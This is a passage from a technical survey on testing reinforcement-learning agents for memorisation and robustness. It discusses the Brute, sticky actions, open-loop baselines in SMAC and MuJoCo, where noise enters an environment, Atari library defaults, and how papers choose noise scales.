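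In the deterministic games, the Brute beat both learning methods on Asterix and Space Invaders and lost on the other three. In an earlier report by Bellemare and colleagues (2015), it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. That report used a different evaluation protocol, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable, but both show that a program with no ability to generalise could look competitive.

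With sticky actions, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score on every game and 96% on Asterix. DQN never lost more than 11%, and Sarsa never more than about 19%. The Brute fails because it can no longer reliably return to the states it has recorded. The chance that 20 changes of action in a sequence all take effect without delay is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Most episodes soon leave the recorded part of the tree, and the program has to start learning again from there.

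All three methods were trained and scored under the same conditions, so the table shows whether a method can learn when outcomes vary, not whether a policy trained without noise would hold up under it. Hausknecht and Stone had studied the second question on 61 Atari games, using networks trained by an evolutionary algorithm. A version that had memorised its moves did much worse under mild randomness. A version trained with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when noise was present.

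Machado and colleagues note that Brute-like methods still perform well when each game begins with a random number of idle frames. If that number is between 0 and 30, there are only 31 possible starts, and the tree can store a good action sequence for each. For the same reason, a replay test should use starts on which the policy has not trained.

A high score for the Brute shows that a method can do well on the benchmark without reacting to events. Other methods may still have succeeded without memorising their moves. DQN's scores in the deterministic games, for example, evidently did not depend much on determinism.

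### Policies that see only the time step

The Brute needs exact repetition, which many benchmarks don't have. A more general check is to run a standard learning algorithm without its observations. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) did this for the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), then perhaps the most popular benchmark for cooperating agents. SMAC consists of 14 small battles from the strategy game StarCraft II. A separate agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. Each battle always starts with the same units in the same positions.

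The researchers trained the policies with two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX. MAPPO is a version of PPO for several agents, and QMIX learns a value for each agent's actions and combines them into a value for the team. The open-loop policies received only the time step and a number identifying the agent, while the closed-loop policies received the usual observations plus the time step. As is normal for these algorithms, a central part of the program had access to the full state of the game during training, so the open-loop policies could learn from well-informed estimates even though they could not react to anything in battle.

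The open-loop policies did significantly worse overall, but the difference varied greatly between maps. A map's name lists its units, so 2s3z has two stalkers and three zealots on each side.

| Open-loop result | Maps |
| --- | --- |
| MAPPO matched its closed-loop version | Several, including 2s3z, 3s5z, 1c3s5z and bane_vs_bane |
| MAPPO was much worse than closed-loop, but still won often | Including 8m_vs_9m and 27m_vs_30m |
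| MAPPO learned nothing, but QMIX did well | 2c_vs_64zg |
| Neither learned a good policy | 5m_vs_6m, 6h_vs_8z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z and corridor |

Fixed sequences thus worked to some extent on 10 of the 14 maps. The researchers trained open-loop QMIX only on maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved, so the results do not fully compare the two algorithms.

A failed open-loop run is weak evidence that a task needs feedback. On the map 2c_vs_64zg, QMIX found a sequence that worked, but if the evaluator had tried only MAPPO, the map would have seemed to require agents to react. Observations can also make a deterministic task easier to learn, since a closed-loop policy can reuse what it has learned in similar situations, while an open-loop policy must learn every time step separately. The setup is worth trying first on a task known to have an open-loop solution. *STORI* could be used for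 this, since its classification of randomness in Atari games includes a deterministic type.

Ellis and colleagues also tested SMAC without training new policies. They hid every feature of the game and tried to predict, from the time step alone, QMIX's estimates of how much reward the team could still expect. The typical error was between 5% and 10% of the average value for most of an episode and peaked at about 15%. They concluded that the observations contributed little.

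This second test is less convincing than the first. The expected future reward falls as a battle goes on, whatever the agents do, so elapsed time alone predicts much of it. The choice between two actions may depend on a difference of a few per cent in that reward, which a prediction error of 10% would hide. The test is more useful for comparing benchmarks, where the researchers subtracted the error that remained when nothing was hidden.

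SMACv2, the response to these findings, changed three things. It draws each team at random from three unit types, with fixed probabilities. It also randomises the starting positions. In some battles the two sides start as mirror images, and in others the enemies surround the agents' units along four diagonals. Finally, it gives units their true sight and attack ranges, except that close-combat units have a minimum attack range. This makes the unit types differ more.

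Open-loop MAPPO could not learn a good policy on any SMACv2 map, including those where ordinary MAPPO and QMIX both won often. Hiding the features increased the prediction error by at least 12% of the average value on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7% on the original SMAC maps.

However, SMACv2 randomises the start of the battle but not the rules of combat. An agent that knows only the time step can't tell which unit it controls, so it is bound to struggle. If the transitions are nearly deterministic, a policy might still do well by observing the line-up once and then playing a fixed sequence of actions for it. A useful additional control would be a policy that sees the first observation and afterwards only the time step. If it matched the closed-loop policy, the benchmark would require agents to recognise the starting situation but not to correct errors during the battle.

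Phan, Ritz and colleagues (2023) went further in *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* with another variant, MessySMAC. It has more varied starting states and adds randomness to the observations, so a single observation at the start is less reliable.

### A simple open-loop controller

A time-step-only network may fail because it has too much to learn. If the evaluator knows roughly what a good movement looks like, a simpler controller can be a stronger test. Walking is rhythmic, so Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2024), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, gave each joint of a simulated robot its own oscillator. The desired position of joint i at time t is

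qᵢ(t) = aᵢ · sin(θᵢ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the size of the swing, bᵢ its centre, and φᵢ a shift in timing relative to the other joints. The angle θᵢ increases at one speed while the sine is positive and at another otherwise, so a leg can move forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. The controller has about a dozen parameters, and an evolutionary search tunes them using only the total return of each episode.

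Two plain sine waves are enough for the swimmer. Each joint swings 0.62 times per second, and the second joint is shifted by 0.95 of a cycle.

The researchers compared the oscillators with four learning methods on five MuJoCo tasks. SAC, PPO and the older DDPG train neural networks, while Augmented Random Search (ARS) trains linear policies. Each method had a budget of one million steps and was trained with ten seeds. The last column shows the oscillators' results with three times that budget.

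| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3× budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

PPO's results for Hopper and Walker are identical, including their standard errors, so one of them is probably a copying mistake.

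The oscillators outscored the learning methods on Swimmer. Since a closed-loop policy could always imitate the oscillators, the learning methods must have missed a better solution. On the other four tasks, the oscillators reached between 23% and 47% of SAC's score with the same budget. The run on HalfCheetah took two minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 80 minutes for SAC. The check therefore takes little computing time, but someone has to design a suitable controller for each kind of task.

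These percentages overstate how well the oscillators walk. By default, the Ant, Hopper and Walker tasks give 1 point per step for staying upright, or 1,000 points over a full episode. Up to 1,000 of the 1,235 points on Ant may therefore come from staying upright. An evaluator should also test a controller that does nothing, and count only the points the open-loop controller scores beyond that.

The controller is also not open-loop in every respect. A standard component called a proportional-derivative (PD) controller converts the desired joint positions into torques:

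torque = k_p · (desired position − actual position) − k_d · joint velocity.

The constants k_p and k_d set how strongly the PD controller reacts. The controller uses each joint's actual position and velocity, so each joint corrects its own errors, but nothing reacts if the whole robot starts to tip over. Raffin and colleagues regard the controller as part of the environment, because real robots usually accept position commands. They also observed that its torques looked periodic, so more oscillators might be able to replace the controller, but they left this for future work. Recording the torques and replaying them from new starting states would be a stricter test.

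### When the open-loop controller is the robust one

The Brute was fragile, but Raffin and colleagues found that an open-loop controller's fragility depends on the disturbance. In two tests, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 or 0.5 to the first value in the trained policies' observations. In two others, they fixed that value at 0 or 5 to simulate a stuck sensor. SAC's performance deteriorated quickly. PPO and ARS were more robust but also lost performance.

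The oscillators were unaffected because they don't use that sensor. The PD controller reads the joints directly from the simulator, and the researchers did not add noise to those readings, so the result does not show that the oscillators would tolerate errors in every sensor.

The researchers then trained SAC with noise of standard deviation 0.2 on the same value, and much of its weakness disappeared. They concluded that the first sensor was not essential for these tasks and that the new policy had learned to ignore it. The ordinary SAC policy had come to depend on that sensor anyway, so a closed-loop policy can be less robust than an open-loop one, even though it has more information.

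Random pushes, by contrast, did affect the oscillators, which cannot detect that the robot is off balance. In this test, a force of 5 newtons pushed the robot in a random direction with a probability of 5% per step, or about 50 times per episode.

The last experiment used a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs between its motors and its legs. The researchers trained SAC and the oscillators in a simulation that included the springs but not the dynamics of the motors. They added no randomness during training, and both controllers commanded joint positions. Over ten test episodes, SAC's average speed fell from 0.81 metres per second in simulation to 0.04 on the real robot. The oscillators were slower in simulation, at 0.55, but reached 0.36 on the real robot, the fastest walk recorded for that robot.

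SAC had learned rapid, jerky commands that worked in the simulator but not on real motors. The oscillators avoided this problem because they can produce only smooth movements. Their advantage came from this restriction, which a closed-loop policy could also have. An open-loop robot still can't recover from a fall, and Raffin and colleagues suggest using oscillators for the basic rhythm and feedback to correct it.

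## Choosing where the noise enters

A controller can look robust or fragile depending on where the noise enters. Raffin and colleagues' oscillators, for example, were immune to noise in one sensor but not to random pushes. In the one-dimensional error model, feedback keeps a pole's error e near 2.3σ under random pushes with standard deviation σ. Without feedback, e grows by 5% per step and reaches about 411σ after 100 steps.

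Suppose the same noise w disturbs the measurement instead. The controller, which subtracts 0.15 of the error it measures, now subtracts 0.15(e + w), so

e′ = 1.05e − 0.15(e + w) = 0.9e − 0.15w,

and the error settles near 0.34σ. The uncorrected pole makes no use of the measurement. If it starts exactly upright, its error stays at zero, and the open-loop controller wins.

### Six entry points

| Entry point | What it tests | What stays deterministic | How it can distort the task |
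| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start state | Coping with unfamiliar situations | Everything after the start | Some starts may rule out a full score |
| Action | Recovering from wrong moves | The response to each executed action | One forced wrong move can be fatal |
| Timing | Tolerating delays | The response to each executed action | Moves that need exact timing may become impossible |
| Dynamics | Handling pushes or changed physics | Every step within an episode, if the change is fixed for that episode | The simulator may enter impossible states |
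| Observation | Acting on unreliable information | The physics | The task may now require memory |
| Reward | Weighing rare losses | The physics | A different behaviour may become the best one |

Observation noise can't expose memorisation, because a policy that replays a fixed list of actions never uses the observations. Reward noise changes the score of such a policy but not its movements. Noise at the other entry points can expose memorisation, although random starts do so only if there are too many to memorise.

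Noise in the dynamics is easiest to justify when the simulated process is itself random. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) uses a simulator of HIV treatment in which drug efficacy varies from step to step. Changing the dynamics is much harder in Atari games, because the rules are in the game's machine code. The Arcade Learning Environment lets users select the games' built-in variants. Space Invaders, for example, has 16 modes and two difficulty levels, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments* page. These 32 variants can test whether a policy still works when the rules change, but each is still deterministic. Atari researchers have therefore mostly randomised the start, the actions or the timing.

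### Random starts in Atari games

The least intrusive protocol begins each episode with a random number of no-ops (actions with no input). The 2015 evaluation of DQN used up to 30, according to yobibyte's 2017 blog post *An overview of the evaluation procedures for the Atari 2600 domain*. At 60 frames per second, 30 idle frames last half a second. After that, the policy has full control and the game is as deterministic as before.

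Nair and colleagues (2015) used human starts instead. They recorded 100 openings per game from a human player, and the agent took over from one of these positions. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but someone has to choose the positions, and the choice affects the scores. For example, an agent can score up to 21 points in a full game of Pong, but Machado and colleagues note that an agent starting late in the game can't reach that total.

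Neither protocol prevents a policy from exploiting exact timing. In Q\*bert, a perfectly timed sequence of actions can trigger bugs, and a random start doesn't stop an agent from doing this later in the episode.

One advantage of a small set of starts is that the evaluator can test them all. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) did so in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*. They wrote 43 safety properties, such as never letting the gun overheat in the game Assault, and ran trained agents from 30 starts with different numbers of no-ops. Since the agents and games were otherwise deterministic, these 30 runs covered every possible episode. In 72 of 301 combinations of agent and property, the agent satisfied the property in all 30 runs. In most of the others, the agent violated it in all or nearly all runs.

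Giacobbe and colleagues took this all-or-nothing pattern to mean that their properties are insensitive to noise. It could also mean that half a second of idling is too weak a disturbance to separate a reliable agent from a lucky one.

### Random actions and random frame skips

With probability ε, random-action noise replaces the agent's chosen action with one drawn uniformly from the legal actions. In many early Atari papers, the policy itself added this noise at test time, because DQN-style agents already explored this way during training. The value of ε varied between papers; yobibyte lists 0.05 for DQN, 0.01 for a tuned version of its successor Double DQN, and 0.001 for a later network design. At one decision every four frames, a five-minute episode has 4,500 decisions, so these values produce about 225, 45 and 4.5 random actions, and the smallest adds almost no noise.

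Having the environment add the noise would be more consistent, but Hausknecht and Stone point out that this raises awkward design questions. The environment could overwrite the agent's chosen action or insert a random one after it, and it could report the change to the agent or conceal it. If it overwrites an action and conceals the change, the agent will credit the result to an action that never took place. If it reports the change, the interface between agent and environment becomes more complex.

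Random frame skips vary how long an action lasts without changing which action the agent chooses. Most Atari agents choose an action only every few frames, and the environment repeats it in between. The frame skip is the number of frames per decision. In older versions of the standard library, the default setting was (2, 5), which excluded the 5, so each action lasted 2, 3 or 4 frames with equal probability. Giacobbe and colleagues give the range as 3 to 5.

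This is enough to disrupt a memorised sequence, since 20 actions can have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different timings. But Machado and colleagues raise three objections:

- The agent has to use frame skipping, and it can't react to anything that happens while an action is running.
- A new action always takes effect immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time.
- The discount on future rewards becomes random. With γ = 0.99 per decision, a reward 60 frames away counts for 0.86 of its value if every action lasts 4 frames, but only 0.74 if every action lasts 2.

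### The sticky-action rule

Machado and colleagues designed sticky actions to meet three requirements:

- The executed action should depend only on the agent's choice and the previously executed action.
- The noise should not make the game harder for algorithms that don't rely on determinism.
- The noise should be easy to add without changing the emulator.

If the agent chooses action a at frame t, the environment executes

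Aₜ = a with probability 1 − ς, or Aₜ₋₁ with probability ς,

where Aₜ₋₁ is the action it executed on the previous frame and ς is the stickiness. In terms of the transition kernel, if b is the previously executed action, then

p_ς(s′ | s, b, a) = (1 − ς) · p(s′ | s, a) + ς · p(s′ | s, b).

The next step now depends on b as well as the game's current state s and action, which makes the environment slightly non-Markovian. Adding b to the state restores the Markov property. A random delay of several frames would need a longer memory, because the environment would have to track how much of the delay remained.

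For the second requirement, Machado and colleagues compared their sticky-action results on 60 games with published scores. They saw DQN and Sarsa perform worse in only three games: Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

Q\*bert also shows how sticky actions differ from other kinds of noise. One wrong move near the edge of the pyramid can cost a life. Suppose an agent is moving towards the edge and switches to a no-op just before it lands there. With sticky actions, each extra frame of the old move requires another unlucky random draw, so the agent will probably stop in time. With a random delay, the old move continues until the delay is over, whatever the agent chooses. Random-action noise can make an agent jump off when it is standing safely. Sticky actions can't do this, because they only repeat actions the agent chose.

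Noise that repeats the previous action has no effect when the agent chooses that action again. Hausknecht and Stone note that a policy that always selects the same action is therefore unaffected. More generally, policies that frequently change actions face more noise than those that hold a button down.

### How much delay sticky actions cause

The usual settings are a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of 4, with a new random draw on every frame. Suppose the agent switches from an old action to a new one. The old action lasts exactly k more frames if the first k draws all repeat it and the next one does not, which has probability

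P(k) = ςᵏ(1 − ς).

Once the new action has run for one frame, any further repeats are of the new action, so the delay is over. The old action runs for all four frames with probability ς⁴, in which case the agent makes its next decision and the new action never takes effect.

| Frames that still run the old action | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 75% |
| 1 | 18.75% |
| 2 | 4.69% |
| 3 | 1.17% |
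| All 4 | 0.39% |

Frame j runs the old action only if all of the first j draws repeat it. The average number of old frames is therefore

0.25 + 0.25² + 0.25³ + 0.25⁴ ≈ 0.33

out of 4, or about 8%. The environment misses one change of action in 256 entirely. An agent that changed its action at every decision, 15 times per second, would lose one about every 17 seconds.

The delay formula in the 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues, (1 − ς)ᵏς, has the two probabilities swapped. The 2018 journal version has the correct formula, ςᵏ(1 − ς). At ς = 0.25, the preprint's formula gives a 25% chance of no delay, whereas its sticky-action rule gives 75%. The incorrect formula would also raise the average delay from a third of a frame to three frames, and the share of missed actions at frame skip 4 from 0.39% to about 32%. Both versions give the same sticky-action rule, so the mistake probably didn't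 affect the experiments, but a programmer who worked from the preprint's formula would build a much noisier environment.

The effect of a stickiness of 0.25 also depends on the frame skip. Without frame skipping, each decision covers a single frame, and 25% of changed actions have no effect in that step. With a frame skip of 16, the chance that all 16 frames run the old action is about one in four billion.

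The order in which a program applies sticky actions and frame skipping also matters. Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of RL algorithms, has a sticky-action wrapper, a layer of code around the environment that makes one random draw per call. If frame skipping happens outside the wrapper, the wrapper draws once per frame, as intended. If the wrapper instead surrounds an environment that already skips frames, one draw decides all four frames. The environment then misses 25% of changed actions entirely, and after a change the old action runs for an average of one frame in four, rather than a third of a frame.

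### A criterion for choosing the noise, and whether it is circular

Before Machado and colleagues proposed their protocol, Hausknecht and Stone compared three kinds of noise on 61 Atari games. One agent, memorizing-NEAT, evolved in the deterministic games, while another, randomized-NEAT, evolved with a 0.5% chance of a random action. They considered a kind of noise ideal if it lowered memorizing-NEAT's scores without lowering randomized-NEAT's.

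Hausknecht and Stone tried starting each episode with a random number of no-ops from 0 to 499, which is up to about eight seconds of idling. This changed the memoriser's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero with and without them, but the method failed because it also badly hurt the randomised agent. Random actions severely disrupted the memoriser even at a probability of 0.5% per frame. Randomly repeated actions, the forerunner of sticky actions, hurt the memoriser just as much and had very little effect on the randomised agent, so Hausknecht and Stone preferred them.

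The evidence is fairly thin. Each result came from a single evaluation of the 61 games, and Hausknecht and Stone normalised the scores separately for each kind of noise, which makes comparisons between kinds less exact. The no-op result is also hard to reconcile with Machado and colleagues' statement that initial no-ops have no effect in Freeway, though the much longer idling in the earlier experiment may explain the difference.

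The criterion can also lead to circular reasoning if researchers call other agents robust because they tolerate the noise it selects. Randomized-NEAT counts as the sound agent because it tolerates noise, and the criterion selects the noise that Randomized-NEAT tolerates best.

The charge is easy to answer for the memorising agents. The Brute is known to memorise by construction, without any noise test, so its collapse under sticky actions is evidence that sticky actions expose memorisation. Randomized-NEAT also evolved with random actions but coped better with repeated ones, so the criterion did more than select the most familiar noise.

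The other half of the criterion is harder to defend. Hausknecht and Stone concluded that no-ops might be too harsh because they hurt the randomised agent. But that agent may have been brittle in unfamiliar starting states, in which case the no-ops exposed a real weakness. We can't use the criterion to distinguish harsh noise from a fragile agent, because applying it means assuming that the agent is sound. Machado and colleagues' second requirement has the same problem. They wanted noise that spares algorithms like DQN, so we would expect DQN to do well under it.

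Sticky actions are thus a good test for memorisation, but passing that test is weak evidence of broader robustness. An evaluator calibrating a new kind of noise can avoid circular reasoning by first classifying some agents with the replay test, then using those agents to choose the noise, and finally testing other agents.

Hausknecht and Stone themselves suggested a different solution for the future, two-player games, in which the other player supplies the randomness.

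### Actions, states and pushes in simulated robots

In the MuJoCo tasks, evaluators who want noise after the start of an episode have to add it themselves. The simplest way is to add a random number to each motor command. The motors could have produced the resulting torques without the noise, so the robot stays in physically possible states. But this noise can disturb the robot only through its motors, and a stumble or a gust of wind may not resemble any motor error.

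Torque limits cause a less obvious distortion. Suppose a policy commands the maximum torque and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Half of the time the noise would push the torque above the limit, and the simulator cuts off the excess. The other half of the time it reduces the torque. On average the motor loses

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.4σ.

A policy that often uses full torque therefore has effectively weaker motors as well as noisier ones, while a policy that stays well within the limits faces only the noise. The loss of strength may explain part of any difference between their scores.

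As with sticky actions, the result depends on how often the program draws the noise. Simulators usually compute several physics steps per action. If the program draws new noise at each of n physics steps, the average torque error over the action has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For five physics steps, that is less than half the standard deviation from a single draw per action.

State noise changes the simulated positions and velocities directly, so that s′ = f(s, a) + w. This is convenient for theoretical work because it turns a deterministic simulator into a transition kernel with a simple formula. However, the parts of a real body constrain one another's positions, and independent noise can violate those constraints. If a robot's foot is 1 mm above the ground and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 mm is added to its height, the foot ends up below the ground 42% of the time.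 The simulator may then push it out with a strong force, making the robot jump or fall for a reason that could not occur in reality. Noise can also bend a joint beyond its limit. A drop in score under state noise may therefore come from how the simulator resolves impossible states.

Changing only the velocities avoids most of these problems, because a sudden change of velocity is what a kick produces. An explicit push is more realistic still. The evaluator applies a force F to some part of the robot for a time Δt, and the simulator works out the consequences, including contacts with the ground. For a free body of mass m, the change of velocity is

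Δv = F · Δt / m,

so the same push disturbs a light robot more than a heavy one. To make a push test reproducible, the evaluator must report the force, its duration, how often it occurs, where on the body it acts and in which direction. Direction is easy to overlook. The standard Hopper and Walker robots can move only forwards, backwards, up and down, and a push from the side does nothing to them. If the program draws directions from a full horizontal circle, these robots absorb part of the noise for free, while the four-legged Ant feels all of it.

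### Random reward penalties

Another way to make the MuJoCo tasks random is to leave the physics alone and add noise to the rewards. Moghimi and Ku adopted this from earlier work on risk-sensitive RL, which aims to avoid very bad outcomes as well as to achieve a high average. In HalfCheetah, where a two-legged robot runs forwards, the reward at time t is

Rₜ = rₜ − 70 · 1[v > 4] · B.

Here rₜ is the original reward, v is the robot's forward speed, and 1[v > 4] equals 1 if the speed is above 4 and 0 otherwise. B is a random number that equals 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A fast robot thus risks a large fine at every step. The formula for Walker and Hopper penalises leaning instead:

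Rₜ = rₜ − c · 1[|θ| > θ₀] · B,

where θ is the angle at which the robot leans. The fine c is 30 for Walker and 50 for Hopper, and the threshold θ₀ is 0.5 and 0.1. If the robot leans more than twice the threshold, the episode ends.

These fines test how a method weighs rare losses, not how well it recovers from a disturbance. If a policy does not depend on past rewards, every run from the same start will contain the same movements, with or without fines. Moghimi and Ku's policies can respond to the fines because their inputs include the reward collected so far.

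The fines change which behaviour scores best on average, as well as the risk. The expected fine for speeding is 7 points per step. HalfCheetah's original reward is roughly the forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, so the robot earns about 4 points per step at the speed limit. To average more than that despite the fines, it would have to run faster than about 11. In Raffin and colleagues' experiments, SAC averaged about 10.5 points per step on this task without fines. Slowing down is therefore a good choice even for a method that is indifferent to risk. If a fast policy scores badly here, that doesn't mean it is fragile, because it was optimised for a different goal.

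Moghimi and Ku optimise a spectral risk measure, a weighted average of the possible returns in which worse returns get at least as much weight as better ones. On these tasks, they gave 20% of the weight to the ordinary average and 80% to the average of the worst 20% of returns. They applied this to TD3 and to TD3+BC, an offline version that also imitates the recorded actions. The scores below are averages over the worst 20% of returns, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert policy 100.

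| Task | TD3 | TD3 with risk measure | TD3+BC (offline) | TD3+BC with risk measure (offline) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 76.4 | 93.3 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Hopper | 95.3 | 99.1 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Walker | 67.0 | 93.6 | 69.8 | 81.9 |

The risk measure improved the worst outcomes on all three tasks when training used new experience, but only on Walker when training was offline. Moghimi and Ku acknowledge that some of the gains may diminish in more complex scenarios, and suggest the method has too few samples of the worst returns to estimate them well. The offline loss on Hopper is uncertain because TD3+BC's score there had a standard deviation of 14.6 across five training seeds.

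### Current defaults in the Atari libraries

An Atari user who keeps the default settings may get sticky actions or a fully deterministic game, depending on the function or version name used to create the environment. The defaults below come from the Farama Foundation, its *ALE Vector Environment Guide* and EnvPool, an older library for running many games in parallel.

| Environment | Frame skip | Stickiness | Initial no-ops |
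| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALE/Pong-v5 | 4 | 0.25 | None |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 | None |
| AtariVectorEnv | 4 | 0 | Up to 30 |
| EnvPool | 4 | 0 | Up to 30 |

AtariVectorEnv is the newer, faster way to run many copies of a game, and its default stickiness is 0 even though it belongs to the same library as the v5 games. Evaluators who switch to it for speed should set the stickiness explicitly.

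According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 is the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any delay. The Foundation asks researchers to use this default and report it. It also warns that the setting can lower an agent's performance, so training curves with different settings are not directly comparable.

Older version names can mislead. Pong-v0 combined random frame skips with a stickiness of 0.25. Pong-v4 had random frame skips without stickiness, and PongNoFrameskip-v4 has neither, so "the v4 environment" could mean a random game or a deterministic one. Since version 0.11 in April 2025, the library has registered only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 names. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* show that v5 also changed in February 2022, when the developers reduced its frame skip from 5 to 4 and restricted each game to the buttons that have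 an effect.

Frame skips can also multiply by accident. A v5 game already skips frames, and a standard preprocessing wrapper may skip them again. Gymnasium's wrapper stops with an error in this case, but others may not.

### Protocols in Atari papers of 2026

Recent papers still follow several protocols. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) is close to Machado and colleagues' recommendations. Its agent plays with sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, receives no information about remaining lives, and trains for 200 million frames. The score is the average return over the last 10% of training, with no separate test phase. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stickiness of 0.25 in both training and evaluation, along with up to 30 initial no-ops.

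*Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) uses the same stickiness and no-ops, but reports an effective frame skip of 16 from two layers of frame skipping. After a change of action, the old action continues for only about 2% of the frames in a decision, compared with 8% at a frame skip of 4. The agent also makes fewer than four decisions per second, so the task differs from the standard one in more than its noise.

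Protocols can vary within a paper. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a stickiness of 0 for Breakout, 0.25 for Space Invaders, and both values for Freeway. In one of its Pong setups, the 200M runs had no stickiness and the 800M run had 0.25, so comparing them would mix the effects of noise and training length. The paper notes beside some of the zero settings that the opponent or the ball is reactive. Reactivity does not rule out memorisation, because a computer opponent that follows fixed rules will react exactly the same way whenever the agent repeats the same moves.

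Other papers leave the amount of noise unclear. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists up to 30 no-ops and a frame skip of 4 in its environment description, but no sticky-action probability. It names Gymnasium and a Stable-Baselines3 wrapper, but readers cannot work out the probability from these because Gymnasium offers both sticky and deterministic versions of each game.

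The rule for ending an episode also affects how much scores vary. In *AtariBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, each run lasts a fixed 30 seconds instead of a full game, partly because scores from full games varied more. This makes comparisons between models more precise, but it does not test robustness.

*Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (2026) tests DIAMOND, a network that predicts the next frame of a game from recent frames and actions. The test leaves out sticky actions to match the games the network learned from, and because they would sometimes make the executed action differ from the chosen one. A wrong prediction could then come from the noise instead of the network.

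## Choosing how much noise to add

The amount of noise added can change which method performs best. *λ-models* (Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of training a program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to estimate values, meaning expected future rewards. One came from MuZero, a program that mastered chess, Go and Atari games, and another from IterVAML, a less common method. The third was a baseline that did not use values when learning the model.

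Because the task of making a simulated humanoid run is deterministic, Voelcker's group added a random number to every motor command. Commands range from −1 to 1, and the added number ranged from −0.2 to 0.2 in one test and from −0.4 to 0.4 in another. All the methods kept their performance with the smaller noise, so testing only at that level would have missed a difference that appeared with the larger noise. At the larger level, the IterVAML version performed somewhat worse than before, and the MuZero version's performance dropped further, to the level of the baseline.

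The difference arises because MuZero's training compares the value of a predicted next state with what the program earned after the real next state, and random transitions can make the two states differ. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. Half of the time, training pairs a prediction of one state with the outcome of the other, which pulls both estimates towards 5. If the states were worth 5.0 and 5.1, this mismatch would hardly matter. As Voelcker and colleagues note, the bias depends on how much the values vary between possible next states. Noise that barely changes these values can't reveal the flaw, even if its standard deviation is large.

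### Reasons for a noise scale

Some papers give no reason for their noise scale. The reasons in the others are mostly of five kinds:

- The researchers copied it from earlier work, as Moghimi and Ku did with their random fines. This makes results comparable, provided the copy is exact.
- They kept the noise small enough to leave the task unchanged. This protects the meaning of the score, but it sets only an upper limit.
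- They judged the noise by its effect on reference agents, as Hausknecht and Stone did with one agent that had memorised its moves and one that had not.
- They measured it on hardware, which is where some of the settings in RobustRLlib come from. This is the best reason if the policy will run on that hardware.
- They swept over a range of sizes, which leaves only the end of the range to choose.

Some robust training methods also need noise to make their uncertainty set well defined, but this doesn't justify any particular amount.

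*DiSProD* (Chatterjee, Chapagain et al., 2023) used a sweep to compare three planners, which are programs that search for good actions using a given model of the environment. The sweep varied the noise level, α, in three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. At α = 0 the planners performed about equally well. As α grew, performance fell less for the new planner, which calculates approximate distributions of future states, than for the other two, which sample individual futures. All three used settings tuned on the deterministic versions of the tasks, so the curves show how well those settings carry over to noise. The two older planners might have done better after retuning.

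Ou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent sweep in *MSK-Bench*, a set of 22 tasks for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. They disturbed the muscle commands, the observations or the strength of the muscles, each at five noise scales, including zero. The robustness score is the average height of the curve of success against noise scale. Of the two best methods, DepRL scored higher than DynSyn-SAC with noisy commands (53.1 to 46.7) and altered muscle strength (39.8 to 34.8), but lower with noisy observations (38.1 to 43.4).

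Such a score depends on where the range ends. Suppose one policy always succeeds up to a noise scale of 0.10 and always fails from 0.15 on, while another succeeds 60% of the time at every scale. Measured in steps of 0.05 up to 0.20, the first policy scores 62.5 and the second 60. Their scores would be 100 and 60 if the range stopped at 0.10, but 31 and 60 if it continued to 0.40.

*Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to a small game in which two agents have to meet at the centre of their range. It uses two sizes of position noise and two of reward noise, but gives no reason for the values.

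| Source | Entry point | Size | Unit | Reason for the size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farama Foundation, Atari v5 | Timing | 0.25 | Probability per frame | Highest value that human play-testers could not detect |
| Yang and colleagues, robots | Action | (1 − e^(−0.01t)) · sin(t) · σ, with σ from 0 to 1 | Standard deviation, in command units | None |
| Yang and colleagues, ant maze | Reward | 0.1, on 10% of steps | Standard deviation, in points | None |
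| Voelcker and colleagues, uniform | Action | ±0.2 and ±0.4 | Limits, in command units | To imitate different levels of randomness |
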